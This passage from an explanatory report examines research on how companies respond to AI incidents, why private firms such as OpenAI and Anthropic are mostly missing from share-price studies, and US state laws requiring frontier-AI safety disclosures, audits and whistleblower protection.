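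The researchers started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks and found that it left out much of what happens in practice. They added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Depending on the database, between 77% and 81% of the classified entries included at least one of these four. The researchers treat denial separately because it can prolong the harm by delaying information that regulators and courts need.

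These figures combine what companies did with what governments and courts did to them, so they don't show how often companies made their products safer. The researchers also didn't check whether the reported responses happened or worked, so a promise to introduce parental controls counts the same as the controls themselves. An article from the first week after an incident also wouldn't include a fix made months later.

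Allmendinger and colleagues give a few examples of companies making changes, and say that all of them followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The order of events can't prove that the pressure caused these changes, but there is even less evidence that the companies' own warnings to investors caused them.

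### Why OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly missing

The samples provide little evidence about OpenAI, or about Anthropic before November 2026, because private companies have no daily share price for an event study and no regular public filings to compare with their incidents.

These studies leave out some of the most important companies because they are private. OpenAI is linked to more incidents in the databases than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC, though many of those were scams or other misuse for which nobody had identified a company. Chincholikar and Chawla excluded 243 incidents because the companies were private.

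The results for listed companies may not apply to OpenAI. Alphabet and Microsoft have large businesses besides AI, so an AI incident threatens only part of their value, while OpenAI depends almost entirely on its models. A similar incident might therefore be more material to OpenAI, and investors might react more strongly if they could trade its shares every day.

Anthropic's flotation will gradually make better studies possible. The method Allmendinger's team used requires an annual report before an incident and another regular report afterwards, so a study like theirs could include only incidents that happen after Anthropic's first annual report.

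Measuring the effect on Anthropic's share price will take longer. Suppose that an average incident costs the company 0.89%, like the cyber incidents, and that its daily abnormal returns eventually settle down to a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. To distinguish the average loss from zero at the usual threshold, researchers would need:

number of incidents = (1.96 × 3 ÷ 0.89)² = about 44

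The incidents would have to be unrelated to each other, and none could coincide with other important news. A single very damaging incident would be much easier to detect.

### State laws that don't depend on materiality

Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies should also disclose serious harm to others even when the harm costs investors nothing. Alternatively, governments could fine companies for the harm, which would make it material to investors. Three US states instead require frontier AI companies to disclose certain safety information whether or not investors would care about it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements.

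| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar rules, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

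These laws apply to private companies as well as listed ones. New York's main duties cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI earns that much in about five days, so staying private won't exempt it.

The incident reports will still cover only a small part of what the databases record, because California's law concentrates on catastrophic risks. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a death or injury caused by losing control of a frontier model, but it wouldn't include Gemini's message to the student or the Turkish outlets' lost readers. The reports go to a state office, and the law exempts them from public-records requests, so investors and users may not learn the details.

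That secrecy has a drawback, because some evidence suggests that public disclosure can make companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But a company may tell officials more if its competitors and potential attackers can't read the report.

The audits in Illinois could reveal problems that a company doesn't recognise as incidents or would prefer not to report. The law requires these audits, so a company can't choose to let them lapse, as it can with the voluntary assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their value will depend largely on how independent the auditors are and how much they can see.

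Whistleblower protection helps when a company hides a problem from everyone outside, including its auditors. But a lawyer quoted by Nolan after OpenAI's dismissals pointed out that it may not cover disclosures to a private safety group. An employee who wants legal protection may therefore have to go to the authorities rather than to an evaluator such as METR.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and OpenAI took in that much revenue every 13 minutes in August.
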